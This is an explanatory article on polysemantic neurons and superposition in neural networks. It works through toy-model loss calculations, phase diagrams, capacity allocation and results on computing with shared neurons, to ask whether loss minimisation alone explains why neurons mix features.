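# Does minimising loss alone explain why neural networks pack several concepts into one neuron?

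## What is a polysemantic neuron, and what does the loss account claim?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated properties of the input. A well-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described this neuron as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers have found such neurons in many trained networks. The usual explanation is that a network with more useful concepts than neurons makes fewer errors by sharing neurons than by leaving concepts out.

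A network of this kind passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's *activation*. A neuron responds to cat faces if its activation is high when the image contains one.

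Neuron 4e:55 had already appeared in *Feature Visualization* (2017), which describes a method for finding out what a neuron responds to. The method starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. With an extra term that favours images unlike one another, it produced cats, foxes and cars for this neuron. These images are better evidence than photographs that happen to activate the neuron, because whatever appears in them got there by raising the activation. Olah and colleagues used such images to answer the suspicion that cats and cars share some subtle visual property. The images show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing intermediate between cats and cars.

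Polysemantic neurons hinder interpretability research, which tries to work out from a network's weights how it produces its outputs. If one neuron represents wheels and a neuron in the next layer represents cars, a large positive weight between them has an obvious meaning. If each neuron has five meanings, the same weight covers 25 possible pairings, and Olah and colleagues note that nobody can consider those one at a time. The problem seems to be worse in language models. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, on which much of the later theory builds, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remarked that neurons with a single clear meaning seem rare in large language models.

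### Features, and when a neuron counts as polysemantic

Researchers call a concept a *feature*, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog snout. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Both terms depend on what counts as a feature, which has proved hard to define satisfactorily. If any function of the input counts, then "cat or car" is a feature and neuron 4e:55 is monosemantic. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes any that a network has discovered but people have not. Elhage and colleagues use a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. It also tends to favour the loss account, because it implies that a neuron that mixes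 cats with cars is a sign that the network is too small.

It can be hard to judge whether the things a neuron responds to are "unrelated". InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right, and Olah and colleagues count this as one feature with two cases. The label "polysemantic" is safest when researchers have made the data themselves. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of input features that are independent random variables, and a neuron that combines those is clearly polysemantic. The label is less certain for language, where a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may simply respond to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard polysemanticity scores to words with several senses. About 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a flagged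 neuron had a word form in common rather than a genuinely different concept. Because the test used words with several senses, the figure does not apply to ordinary text, but the result means that a count of "polysemantic" neurons can include many that are less mixed than they look.

A feature need not have a neuron to itself. One can picture the activations of a layer as a point in *activation space*, which has one axis for each neuron. A feature then corresponds to a direction in that space, and a neuron's own axis is just one direction among many. If feature *i* is present with strength *x*ᵢ and has the direction *w*ᵢ, the layer's activations are the sum

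*h* = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + *x*₃*w*₃ + …

This additive behaviour of features is an assumption. Elhage and colleagues think the evidence favours it, and nearly all the mathematics on the subject starts from it.

### Polysemanticity is an observation, superposition a proposed cause

A layer with two neurons and two features, dog snout and car wheel, can be drawn on a sheet of paper, with the neurons as the horizontal and vertical axes and the features as arrows of length 1. (For simplicity, activations here can be negative as well as positive.) If the snout arrow lies along the horizontal axis and the wheel arrow along the vertical one, each neuron responds to one feature. If both arrows are turned 45 degrees counterclockwise, the snout arrow ends at (0.71, 0.71) and the wheel arrow at (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons respond to both features. The arrows are still at right angles, and turning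 them back recovers the strength of each feature exactly. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rotation to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. Polysemanticity is an observation about how neurons respond. *Superposition* means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. The rotated layer is polysemantic but has no superposition, because it represents only two features in two dimensions.

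For superposition the sheet needs a third arrow. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with red, green and blue, which they place 120 degrees apart:

- red at (1, 0)
- green at (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue at (−1/2, −√3/2)

To measure how much of a colour is present, one finds how far the point *h* lies along that colour's arrow. When red alone is present at full strength, the measurements are 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others. The two −1/2 values are *interference*, the error from partly reading one feature's activity as another's. Here a ReLU sets them to zero because they are negative, so the reading is exact.

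Points become ambiguous when all three colours are present. A salmon pink with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3 lands on the point (1/3, 0). A dark red with red at 1/3 and no green or blue lands on the same point, so no later layer can distinguish the two. If at most two colours are ever present at once, each point represents only one mix of colours.

Sharing therefore works best with *sparse* features, which are rarely present. Sparsity is usually measured by the activation probability *p*, the share of inputs in which the feature occurs, or by the sparsity *S* = 1 − *p*. Two independent features with *p* = 0.01 occur together in one input out of 10,000.

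### The argument from loss

Olah and colleagues got the idea that sharing neurons is economical from a circuit in InceptionV1. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom of its window and car windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had a clean car detector and then mixed it with something else. They suggested that mixing saves neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. The circuit rules out the explanation that the network never managed to separate cars from dogs. It does not show that the mixing reduces errors, which would take a comparison with a network that kept the two apart.

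"Deliberate" can only be a figure of speech, since training only adjusts the network's weights. The weights start at random values. A *loss* function turns the network's errors on its training examples into a single number. *Gradient descent* lowers that number by calculating how a small change in each weight would change the loss, moving every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeating this many times. So an explanation that says polysemantic neurons arise because they are useful has to show how they help reduce the loss.

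The *loss account* does this. It is the claim that neurons are polysemantic because sharing them gives the lowest loss when useful features outnumber neurons. Something close to it is the standard view. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls superposition a "widely accepted explanation", and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, suggests that polysemanticity may be an efficient way to code many features in few dimensions rather than a failure of training. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

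1. There are more useful features than neurons.
2. The features are sparse.
3. Sharing neurons adds less to the loss than dropping the surplus features would.
4. Training gets close to the lowest loss.
5. The sharing shows in single neurons, and not only in the layer as a whole.

If all five hold, trained networks should contain polysemantic neurons. They are not equally secure.

Elhage and colleagues assume the surplus of features. They say that a real network could represent an enormous number of potentially useful features, and they build the surplus into their artificial data. A feature is useful if representing it lowers the loss, and some features lower it far more than others. In a classifier that distinguishes many dog breeds, a floppy-ear detector may be among the most useful features. They also treat sparsity as a plausible fact about the world, since most positions in an image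 contain no dog head and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

When there are more features than neurons, a network can make features share neurons, or it can represent the most valuable features and ignore the rest. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues do the latter when features are present most of the time. Ivanitskiy and colleagues appeal to the pigeonhole principle, which says that *n* features cannot each have their own neuron if there are fewer than *n* neurons, but this applies only to the features a network represents. The argument therefore depends mostly on the comparison between sharing neurons and dropping features.

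The comparison is closer than one might expect because a space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Interference between these directions is small and occurs only when one of the features is active, and a nonlinear function can filter part of it out. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* treats the same comparison as a matter of allocation. Each feature receives some *capacity*, a fraction of a dimension between 0 and 1, and the fractions cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so giving one feature more leaves less for the others.

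The premise that training comes close to the lowest loss does not by itself show which arrangement of neurons a network has learned. Suppose the best arrangement with shared neurons has a loss of 0.100 and the best one without them has a loss of 0.101. A network that stops training at 0.105 is close to the lowest loss but could have either arrangement. The inference depends on whether the advantage of sharing is large compared with the remaining gap between the network's loss and the lowest loss. Gradient descent can miss the optimum even in toy models. In one experiment with five features and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that it often ended in suboptimal solutions, so they had to train each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss.

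Elhage and colleagues call polysemanticity "inevitable" once a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Strictly, the count guarantees only that some neuron takes part in more than one feature, and it doesn't determine which features share a neuron. A layer of 100 neurons with 101 features could give 99 neurons one feature each and put the remaining two on the last one. How far the mixing spreads depends partly on whether the layer has a *privileged basis*, which means that something about its design, such as an activation function applied to each neuron separately, encourages features to align with individual neurons.

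The loss account does not exclude other causes of polysemantic neurons. The rotated arrows are one, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, adds redundancy caused by noise during training. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model. The loss account's premises could all be true of a network and still explain only some of its polysemantic neurons.

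### What "minimising loss explains it" can mean

People who accept the argument can mean different things by it. The most modest claim is that, of all possible settings of the weights, the one with the lowest loss has shared neurons. For a small enough model, this can be worked out mathematically without training anything. Elhage and colleagues calculated and compared the losses of three natural arrangements of two features in one dimension. Shi and colleagues caution that such a calculation covers only the candidates someone thought to include. They also distinguish it from the diagrams of trained toy models, which show where training ended up.

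A claim about performance is that a particular trained network has a low loss *because* its neurons are shared. One could test this by undoing the sharing, keeping the number of neurons the same, and seeing whether the loss rises. The claim can be true however the sharing came about. For example, cats and cars might end up on the same neuron by chance early in training, and later layers might come to depend on that arrangement. Undoing it would then raise the loss, even though the benefit of sharing wasn't what put cats and cars together.

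The loss account can also be read as a claim about training, that the steps gradient descent takes to lower the loss move features onto shared neurons. Each step depends only on the slope of the loss at the current weights, not on where the lowest point lies, so a fact about the optimum can explain the outcome only if the slopes lead there from the starting weights. Gradient descent may produce sharing and get stuck in it even though a better solution without sharing exists. Or the optimum may have shared neurons, while the random starting weights determine which features share them.

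Most of the toy-model calculations are about the optimum, the solution with the lowest loss. Why a particular network's neurons are polysemantic seems much more like a question about the training process. Using the calculations to answer it requires assuming that training gets close to the lowest loss.

### Which loss?

The word "loss" is itself ambiguous. The *task loss* measures the network's errors on its task. The *training objective* is the quantity that training actually minimises, and it often contains penalties as well:

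training objective = task loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. An L1 penalty adds up absolute values, for instance of the activations, and so favours layers in which most neurons are silent. The formula that Elhage and colleagues give for their main toy model is a weighted sum of squared errors with no penalty, so for that formula the two quantities are the same.

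Elsewhere they can differ, as the two arrows on the sheet of paper show. The network can make exactly the same errors with the arrows on the axes or at 45 degrees, provided the next layer adjusts for the rotation, so the task loss does not favour clean neurons over mixed ones. An L1 penalty on the activations does favour them. When the dog snout alone is present at strength 1, the penalty is 1 with the arrows on the axes and about 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 with the arrows turned. The squares of the arrows' coordinates add up to the same total in both positions, so weight decay on the weights that set the arrows is the same for both. Elhage and colleagues accordingly list L1 regularisation, alongside activation functions, as a way to give a layer a privileged basis.

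In that example the penalty favours clean neurons, but a penalty can also favour polysemantic ones. Shi and colleagues describe models with enough neurons for every feature, in which random initial weights draw several features towards the same neuron, and either noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity then keeps them there. We can say that minimising loss helped to produce those polysemantic neurons only if we count the penalty as part of the loss, rather than just the errors on the task. The random initial weights are not part of the loss under either definition, so the loss account leaves out their role.

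## How can sharing a neuron lower the loss?

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model small enough for them to calculate and compare the loss from sharing neurons and the loss from dropping features. The network's only task is to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then restore the list.

### The toy model and its loss

The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The hidden layer *h* = *Wx* has *m* dimensions, fewer than *n*. Column *i* of the matrix *W* is feature *i*'s arrow *w*ᵢ, so *Wx* is the sum *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … To restore the list, the network measures how far *h* lies along each arrow, adds a constant *b* called the bias, and applies a ReLU:

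*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

For a single feature this means

*x*′ᵢ = ReLU( |*w*ᵢ|² *x*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ )

The first term is the feature's own signal, which comes through at full strength if its arrow has length 1. The second term is the interference from the other features. The product *w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ is zero for arrows at right angles, positive for arrows that point in similar directions and negative for arrows that point away from each other. The bias can supply a feature's average value as a constant guess if the network leaves that feature out. For a feature the network stores, a negative bias can cancel small amounts of interference.

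The loss adds up the squared errors over all inputs and features:

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

The importance *I*ᵢ stands for how much a real task would suffer from an error in that feature.

### Why a linear network gains nothing

Without the final ReLU, the network is linear. Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result about linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like the sum of two terms:

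*L* ~ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (1 − |*w*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ (*w*ⱼ·*w*ᵢ)²

They call the first term *feature benefit*, because it shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second term is interference.

With two features of importance 1 and a single hidden dimension, the arrows are just two numbers, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the formula simplifies to

*L* ~ 1 + (1 − *w*₁² − *w*₂²)²

The loss can't fall below 1. Storing the first feature and dropping the second (*w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 0) gives exactly 1. Dividing the dimension equally, with both weights at about 0.71, also gives 1. Storing both features at full length gives 2, whether the weights have the same or opposite signs, because the formula squares the interference. So a linear network that shares a dimension can match the loss it would get by dropping a feature, but can't beat it. Larger linear networks also never benefit from representing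 more features than they have dimensions.

### What the ReLU changes

The effect of the ReLU depends on how many features are active at once. If two independent features each occur with probability *p* = 0.1, then 81% of inputs contain neither, 18% contain exactly one and 1% contain both. When features are this rare, inputs with a single active feature account for most of the loss that the network can do something about. For a single feature at full strength, the two terms become

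Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (1 − ReLU(|*w*ᵢ|² + *b*ᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*w*ⱼ·*w*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)²

The interference is now inside a ReLU, so it adds nothing to the loss when it is negative, as with the three colours. Suppose the network stores the two features with opposite signs, *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −1, and no bias. When only the first feature is active, the reading for the second is −1, which the ReLU turns into the correct answer, 0. The linear network's loss for this arrangement was 2, but with the ReLU the loss is 0 for inputs with one active feature. Dropping a feature still produces an error whenever that feature occurs.

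The arrangement produces errors when an input contains both features. If their strengths are 0.8 and 0.3, the hidden unit holds 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Both are wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two strengths.

### Two features and one hidden unit

The full comparison averages over all inputs, with both features equally important and each present with probability *p*.

If the network drops the second feature, it restores the first exactly. The best constant output for the second is its mean, *p*/2, which gives an expected squared error equal to the feature's variance. The mean square of a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so the feature's mean square is *p*/3 and its variance is *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

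If the network stores the two features with opposite signs, it makes errors only when both are present, which happens with probability *p*². Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two features' random strengths, which gives a mean squared error of 1/6. The two outputs together give 1/3, so the expected loss is *p*²/3.

| *p* | Loss from dropping one feature | Loss from sharing |
|---|---|---|
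| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| 0.5 | 0.1042 | 0.0833 |
| 0.9 | 0.0975 | 0.2700 |

Sharing a neuron gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when *p*²/3 is less than *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Dividing by *p* and collecting terms gives (7/12)*p* < 1/3, so the two strategies give equal loss at *p* = 4/7, or about 0.57. At *p* = 0.1, dropping a feature gives about nine times the loss of sharing, but at *p* = 0.9, sharing gives almost three times the loss of dropping. Sharing has a large advantage for rare features because the loss from dropping one is roughly proportional to *p*, while the loss from sharing is proportional to *p*².

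This calculation compares only two arrangements, and it gives the dropped feature a bias but the shared features none. Tom McGrath, then a research scientist at DeepMind, removed both restrictions in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. He solved the two-feature case for every possible pair of weights, without biases, and found a solution that wasn't in the original comparison. It applies when features are common and both matter. Both weights are about 0.71 with the same sign, so each output is the average of the two features. The loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4, the same as from dropping a feature and giving it the best bias, so the break-even point against weights of 1 and −1 is still 4/7. Making those last two weights slightly larger in size reduces their loss a little and moves the break-even point to about 0.58.

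McGrath's third solution also complicates the contrast between sharing a neuron and dropping a feature. Its unit averages two features, so it responds to both and is polysemantic, but the loss is no lower than if the unit represented one feature and left the other to a bias. Sharing lowers the loss only in the solution with opposite signs.

### The phase diagram

Features usually differ in importance. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second, "extra" feature have importance *I*, no greater than 1. Dropping the extra feature now costs only *I* times as much as before, while sharing also damages the more important feature. Sharing wins when

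*p* < 4*I* / (2 + 5*I*)

With *I* = 1, the limit is 4/7 again. With *I* = 0.1, it falls to 0.16, so an unimportant feature has to be much rarer before the benefit of storing it outweighs the harm to an important one. If the extra feature is ten times as important as the first, the limit is also 0.16, but then the first feature is the one to drop.

Elhage and colleagues plotted this as a *phase diagram*, a term from physics for a chart of the conditions under which a substance is solid, liquid or gas. One axis was the importance of the extra feature, from 0.1 to 10, and the other was how often features occur, from always to 1% of the time. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They also drew a theoretical version from the exact losses of three arrangements: dropping the extra feature, dropping the first one, or storing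 both with opposite signs.

The two diagrams had the same three regions. The boundaries are sharp in the theoretical diagram because the best arrangement switches abruptly where two loss curves cross. In the diagram from trained networks, the boundaries were blurrier near the point where all three regions meet. McGrath's solution explains this because the best weights there shift smoothly as sparsity changes, instead of jumping between the fixed candidates.

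The diagram also depends on the activation function. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the experiment and found that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other functions. The number 4/7 is therefore specific to this model, with its ReLU and evenly distributed strengths.

### More features than pairs can hold

With one hidden dimension there are only two directions, so at most two features can share it without positive interference. More dimensions allow other arrangements. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features of varying importance and two hidden dimensions, the result depended on sparsity:

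- With features always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three.
- At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows and dropped the fifth.
- At 90% sparsity it stored all five, with their arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

In the pentagon, the bias removes interference between neighbouring features. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so with arrows of length 1, an active feature adds about 0.31 to each neighbour's reading. Because this interference is positive, the ReLU alone doesn't remove it. A bias of −0.31 would, but it would also reduce the active feature's own reading from 1 to 0.69. The network can correct that by lengthening the arrows so that every product of arrows is about 1.45 times as large. With a bias of −0.45, a feature at full strength then has a reading of 1 and its neighbours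 have readings of 0.

The correction is exact only at full strength. A feature at strength 0.5 now gives a reading of about 0.28, so fitting in the extra feature makes the network underestimate weak ones. This error arises even when only one feature is active, unlike the error from two opposite arrows. That helps explain why the pentagon appears only when the features are rarer still.

### Computing with shared neurons

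So far the network has only stored features and restored them. A layer in a real network also has to compute something, and it is less obvious that neurons can do this while they represent several features at once. Elhage and colleagues tested this with the absolute value function, which makes negative numbers positive. Two ReLU neurons can compute it exactly:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

A network trained with three features and six hidden neurons used two neurons for each feature, one for positive inputs and the other for negative ones.

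They then increased the number of features to 100 and gave the network 40 hidden neurons. The inputs ranged from −1 to 1. Without sharing, 40 neurons can compute the absolute values of 20 features. Each feature had 0.8 times the importance of the one before it, so the 80 least important features together made up only about 1% of the total importance. Because the hidden neurons had their own ReLUs, rotating the hidden layer would change what the network computes, unlike in the storage model.

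Whether neurons were monosemantic depended on how often the features were present:

- At *p* = 1 and *p* = 0.3, every neuron represented a single feature.
- At *p* = 0.1, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic.
- At *p* = 0.03, a small number were highly polysemantic and represented features of low importance.
- At *p* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.003, more neurons became polysemantic, and they became more mixed.
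- At *p* = 0.001, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

The numbers of features and neurons did not change throughout, so a surplus of features didn't by itself produce polysemantic neurons. At *p* = 0.3 the network left out most of the features. In the intermediate cases it had both clean and mixed neurons, with the most important features mostly on clean ones.

Many of the mixed neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. Such a neuron looks monosemantic on the inputs that activate it most strongly and mixed on inputs that activate it less. Elhage and colleagues point out that researchers had seen the same pattern in language models.

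In one trained network, a pair of neurons limited the interference. One neuron takes in the first feature with weight 2 and the second with weight −1/2. Its output weights are 1/2 for the first feature and 2 for the second. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, and the first output is correct at 1, but the second output receives 4 when it should receive nothing. If the second feature is −1, the activation is 1/2, the second output is correct at 1, and the first receives only 1/4. So almost all the interference is from the first feature to the second output. The other neuron pushes the second output down whenever the first feature would disturb it, and the output ReLU sets any negative result to zero.

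These experiments show which solutions training reached, but Elhage and colleagues provide more direct evidence on whether sharing helps. They report that an L1 penalty on the hidden activations easily removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the penalty also shrinks activations that have nothing to do with sharing.

### How many features can a layer hold?

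The squared error is hard to analyse when there are many features, so Ivanitskiy and colleagues kept the formula ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*) but simplified the task. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the output only has to be positive for exactly the features that are present. They then proved how many features can be active at once before the network makes errors.

The number of features that can be active at once depends on whether they are random or chosen to interfere as much as possible. In a layer of *d* neurons with *n* features, where *n* is much larger than *d*, the interference between two features is at least about 1/√*d* if their directions are spread as evenly as possible. In the worst case, the contributions of *k* active features all have the same sign and add up to about *k*/√*d*. This sum stays below the signal from a feature that is present only if *k* is at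 most of the order of √*d*. If the active features are random, their contributions partly cancel and the total is closer to √(*k*/*d*), so the layer can handle up to the order of *d*/log *n* active features. The logarithm appears because the readings for all *n* features have to be right at the same time.

For example, fifty arrows in 25 dimensions can be arranged so that every pair has an interference of exactly 1/7 or −1/7. By the theorem, a suitable bias then makes the reading correct for every combination of up to three active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also illustrate the method with a combination of six, which this arrangement reads correctly although the theorem doesn't cover it.

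This result limits how many features a layer can store, even though it has exponentially many directions almost at right angles. If each of *n* features is present with probability *p*, about *pn* are active at once. Keeping this number below *d*/log *n*, where *d* is the number of neurons, limits *n* to about *d*/(*p* log *n*). A layer can store more features if they are rarer, but for a fixed *p*, *n* grows no faster than *d*. Elhage and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

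The guarantees require the arrows to be spread fairly evenly. This is a reasonable assumption for the toy model, because *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves that the model's features settle into balanced arrangements called tight frames once they use all the available capacity. But Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove only that suitable weights and biases exist. These may not be the ones that minimise the squared error or that gradient descent finds.

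### How much can shared neurons compute?

Similar results exist for computation. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that has to work out, for every pair of *m* features, whether both are present. The obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair, which computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). This is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, this solution takes 499,500 neurons, all monosemantic.

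Their alternative connects each neuron to a random selection of features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it activates when at least two features in its selection are present. A single neuron then says very little about any particular pair. But every pair belongs to the selections of several neurons, and averaging those neurons' activations gives approximately the right answer. Other active features disturb some of the neurons in the average, but if few features are active at once the total error stays small. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, a single layer needs about √*m* neurons for this even when its inputs are in superposition. For networks with many layers, Hänni and colleagues give about *m*^(2/3), because extra layers have to stop the errors from building up. (The paper's abstract gives this larger number for the single layer too.)

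Every neuron in this construction is polysemantic, and the saving is very large. This supports the loss account less directly than it might seem, because another of their theorems shows that a sufficiently wide layer with *random* weights also contains the answers for all the pairs, before any training. Adding the activations of neurons whose weights have the same sign for both features in a pair, and subtracting the rest, gives the answer for that pair. When both features are present, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and produce larger activations on average, but when either is absent, the two groups cancel out.

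So being able to read many features from mixed neurons doesn't show that training put those features there to reduce the loss. Hänni and colleagues warn that some features a researcher detects in a network may play no part in its later computations. They also note that their results hold for large *m* and for features that are either present or absent, and that nobody knows how many of the features in real networks are sparse.

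In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how few neurons a network needs to compute any given list of *m*′ pairs when its inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. Their main argument counts the possible lists. There are so many that specifying one takes about *m*′ log *m*′ bits, which the network's weights have to contain. A layer of *n* neurons has about *n*² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *n* has to be at least of the order of √(*m*′ log *m*′). Equivalently, *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features.

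Hänni and colleagues need fewer neurons, which is compatible with the limit because their layer computes every pair. That task is always the same, so the layer's weights don't have to specify a list of pairs. Whatever reads the layer's output can then select the relevant pairs.

Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them. If only a few features are active at once, the number of neurons needed to store *m*′ features grows only with log *m*′. Adler and Shavit describe this gap as exponential. Even so, doubling the number of neurons almost quadruples the limit on how many features a network can compute. They also give a construction that comes close to this limit without errors, as long as few features are active at once. According to them, later experiments found that small networks trained by gradient descent use one of the construction's techniques.

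### A case that probably was not computation in superposition

A low loss can be misleading evidence that a network computes with shared neurons. In 2025, Braun and colleagues presented a toy network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions, one for each input, with only 50 neurons. Its loss was lower than expected of a network that computes 50 of the functions correctly and ignores the rest, so sharing neurons seemed to improve the computation.

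Later in 2025, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the advantage to a flaw in the task. The network had a noisy path that carried its inputs around the 50 neurons, so the correct answer for each function contained small amounts of the other inputs. When the researchers separated this unintended mixing from the ReLU functions, they found that the network's advantage grew with the strength of the mixing and disappeared when they removed it. The directions the neurons learned also lay mostly along the 50 strongest positive directions of the mixing. The network had apparently reduced its loss by predicting the mixing, and it did not compute the 100 functions any better than a network without sharing would.

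The finding is consistent with the two-feature calculation. In the other toy models, sharing adds little loss because a ReLU after the output weights discards negative interference. The network of Braun and colleagues has no ReLU there, which may be part of the reason sharing didn't help. But the case shows that computing many functions with few neurons isn't always the best solution when features are sparse, and that something other than sharing can bring the loss below the no-sharing baseline.

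### When sharing is optimal

The comparisons in this section also hold the number of neurons fixed. Elhage and colleagues question that choice, since the resources needed to run a network depend mainly on the number of calculations. In an ordinary network, each neuron needs the same computation whether or not it is active, so it is more efficient to give a neuron several rare features. If inactive neurons needed no computation, a separate neuron for each feature would need about as much as one polysemantic neuron and would avoid the interference. Their preliminary calculations suggest that sharing would not be optimal in that case. Some architectures avoid part of the computation for inactive neurons by activating only a fraction of their neurons for each input, and Elhage and colleagues expect less superposition in them.

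McGrath's solution covers every choice of weights in the two-feature model without biases, for a fixed number of neurons. It confirms that sharing a neuron can give the lowest possible loss in a small model when features rarely occur together and a nonlinear output removes the interference between them.

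## Which features share when capacity is allocated optimally?

A network with two features and one hidden unit has a single dimension to divide. A wider layer has more dimensions, but also many more features that could use them, and some of those features matter more than others. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022, revised 2025), the fullest statement of the loss account, treats a layer's dimensions as a fixed total and works out which division among features gives the lowest loss. In its model, the most important features get a dimension each, the least important get nothing, and those in between share.

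### Measuring a feature's share of the layer

The calculation needs a number for how much of a dimension each feature gets. Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of feature *i* as

*C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ·*w*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)²

where *w*ᵢ is the feature's arrow and the sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. If the arrow is at right angles to all the others, only the feature's own term is left in the sum and the capacity is 1. Any overlap with another arrow makes the sum larger and the capacity smaller. A feature with no arrow at all counts as having a capacity of 0.

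In the three-colour example, the red arrow's product with itself is 1 and its products with green and blue are −1/2 each, so its capacity is 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. Together, the three colours use 3 × 2/3 = 2 dimensions, which is all that are available. Each of two opposite arrows has a capacity of 1/2, and each arrow of the pentagon has a capacity of 2/5. Shi and colleagues show that capacity is the same quantity Elhage and colleagues call feature dimensionality.

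If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, *C*ᵢ is also the fraction of the variance in feature *i*'s reading that comes from the feature itself, and the rest is interference. But capacity does not measure how well the network represents the feature. A feature whose arrow has length 0.01 and is at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, even though it barely affects the layer.

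The features' capacities never add up to more than the number of dimensions, but they can add up to less. Two arrows of equal length 45 degrees apart on a sheet of paper have a capacity of 2/3 each, so they leave two thirds of a dimension unused. Arrows use all the dimensions only if they are spread evenly, or fall into groups at right angles to one another, with each group spread evenly. Trained toy models come close to this, but nobody has checked it in other models. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 ReLU networks with 1,024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The capacities added up to approximately the number of dimensions throughout, with slightly more left over when features were very sparse.

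### Why marginal gains have to be equal

A feature's *marginal gain* is the rate at which the loss falls as its capacity increases. If two features have capacities between 0 and 1 and different marginal gains, moving a little capacity to the one with the larger gain lowers the loss. In the best allocation, all features with a fraction of a dimension therefore have the same marginal gain. A feature with a full dimension (capacity 1) can have a larger marginal gain because its capacity cannot increase, and a feature with capacity 0 can have a smaller one because its capacity cannot decrease.

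Equal marginal gains are necessary for the best allocation, but they do not guarantee it. Whether an allocation is best also depends on how a feature's marginal gain changes as its capacity grows.

If returns diminish, the first tenth of a dimension given to a feature lowers the loss more than the last tenth. The allocation therefore settles where a little more capacity would lower the loss equally for each feature, and features share dimensions.

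If returns increase, each addition to a feature's capacity lowers the loss more than the one before. Two features with half a dimension each may have equal marginal gains, but shifting capacity from one to the other raises the recipient's marginal gain and lowers the other's, so the loss is lower when one of them gets the whole dimension. The best allocation can therefore contain at most one feature with a fraction of a dimension, and since the total is a whole number, every feature gets either a full dimension or nothing.

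Whether features share thus depends on the shape of this returns curve, and working that out requires a particular network and a particular loss.

### A model with an exact solution

Scherlis and colleagues chose a network that has to add up squares. Its inputs *x*ᵢ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and its target is

*y* = *v*₁*x*₁² + *v*₂*x*₂² + *v*₃*x*₃² + …

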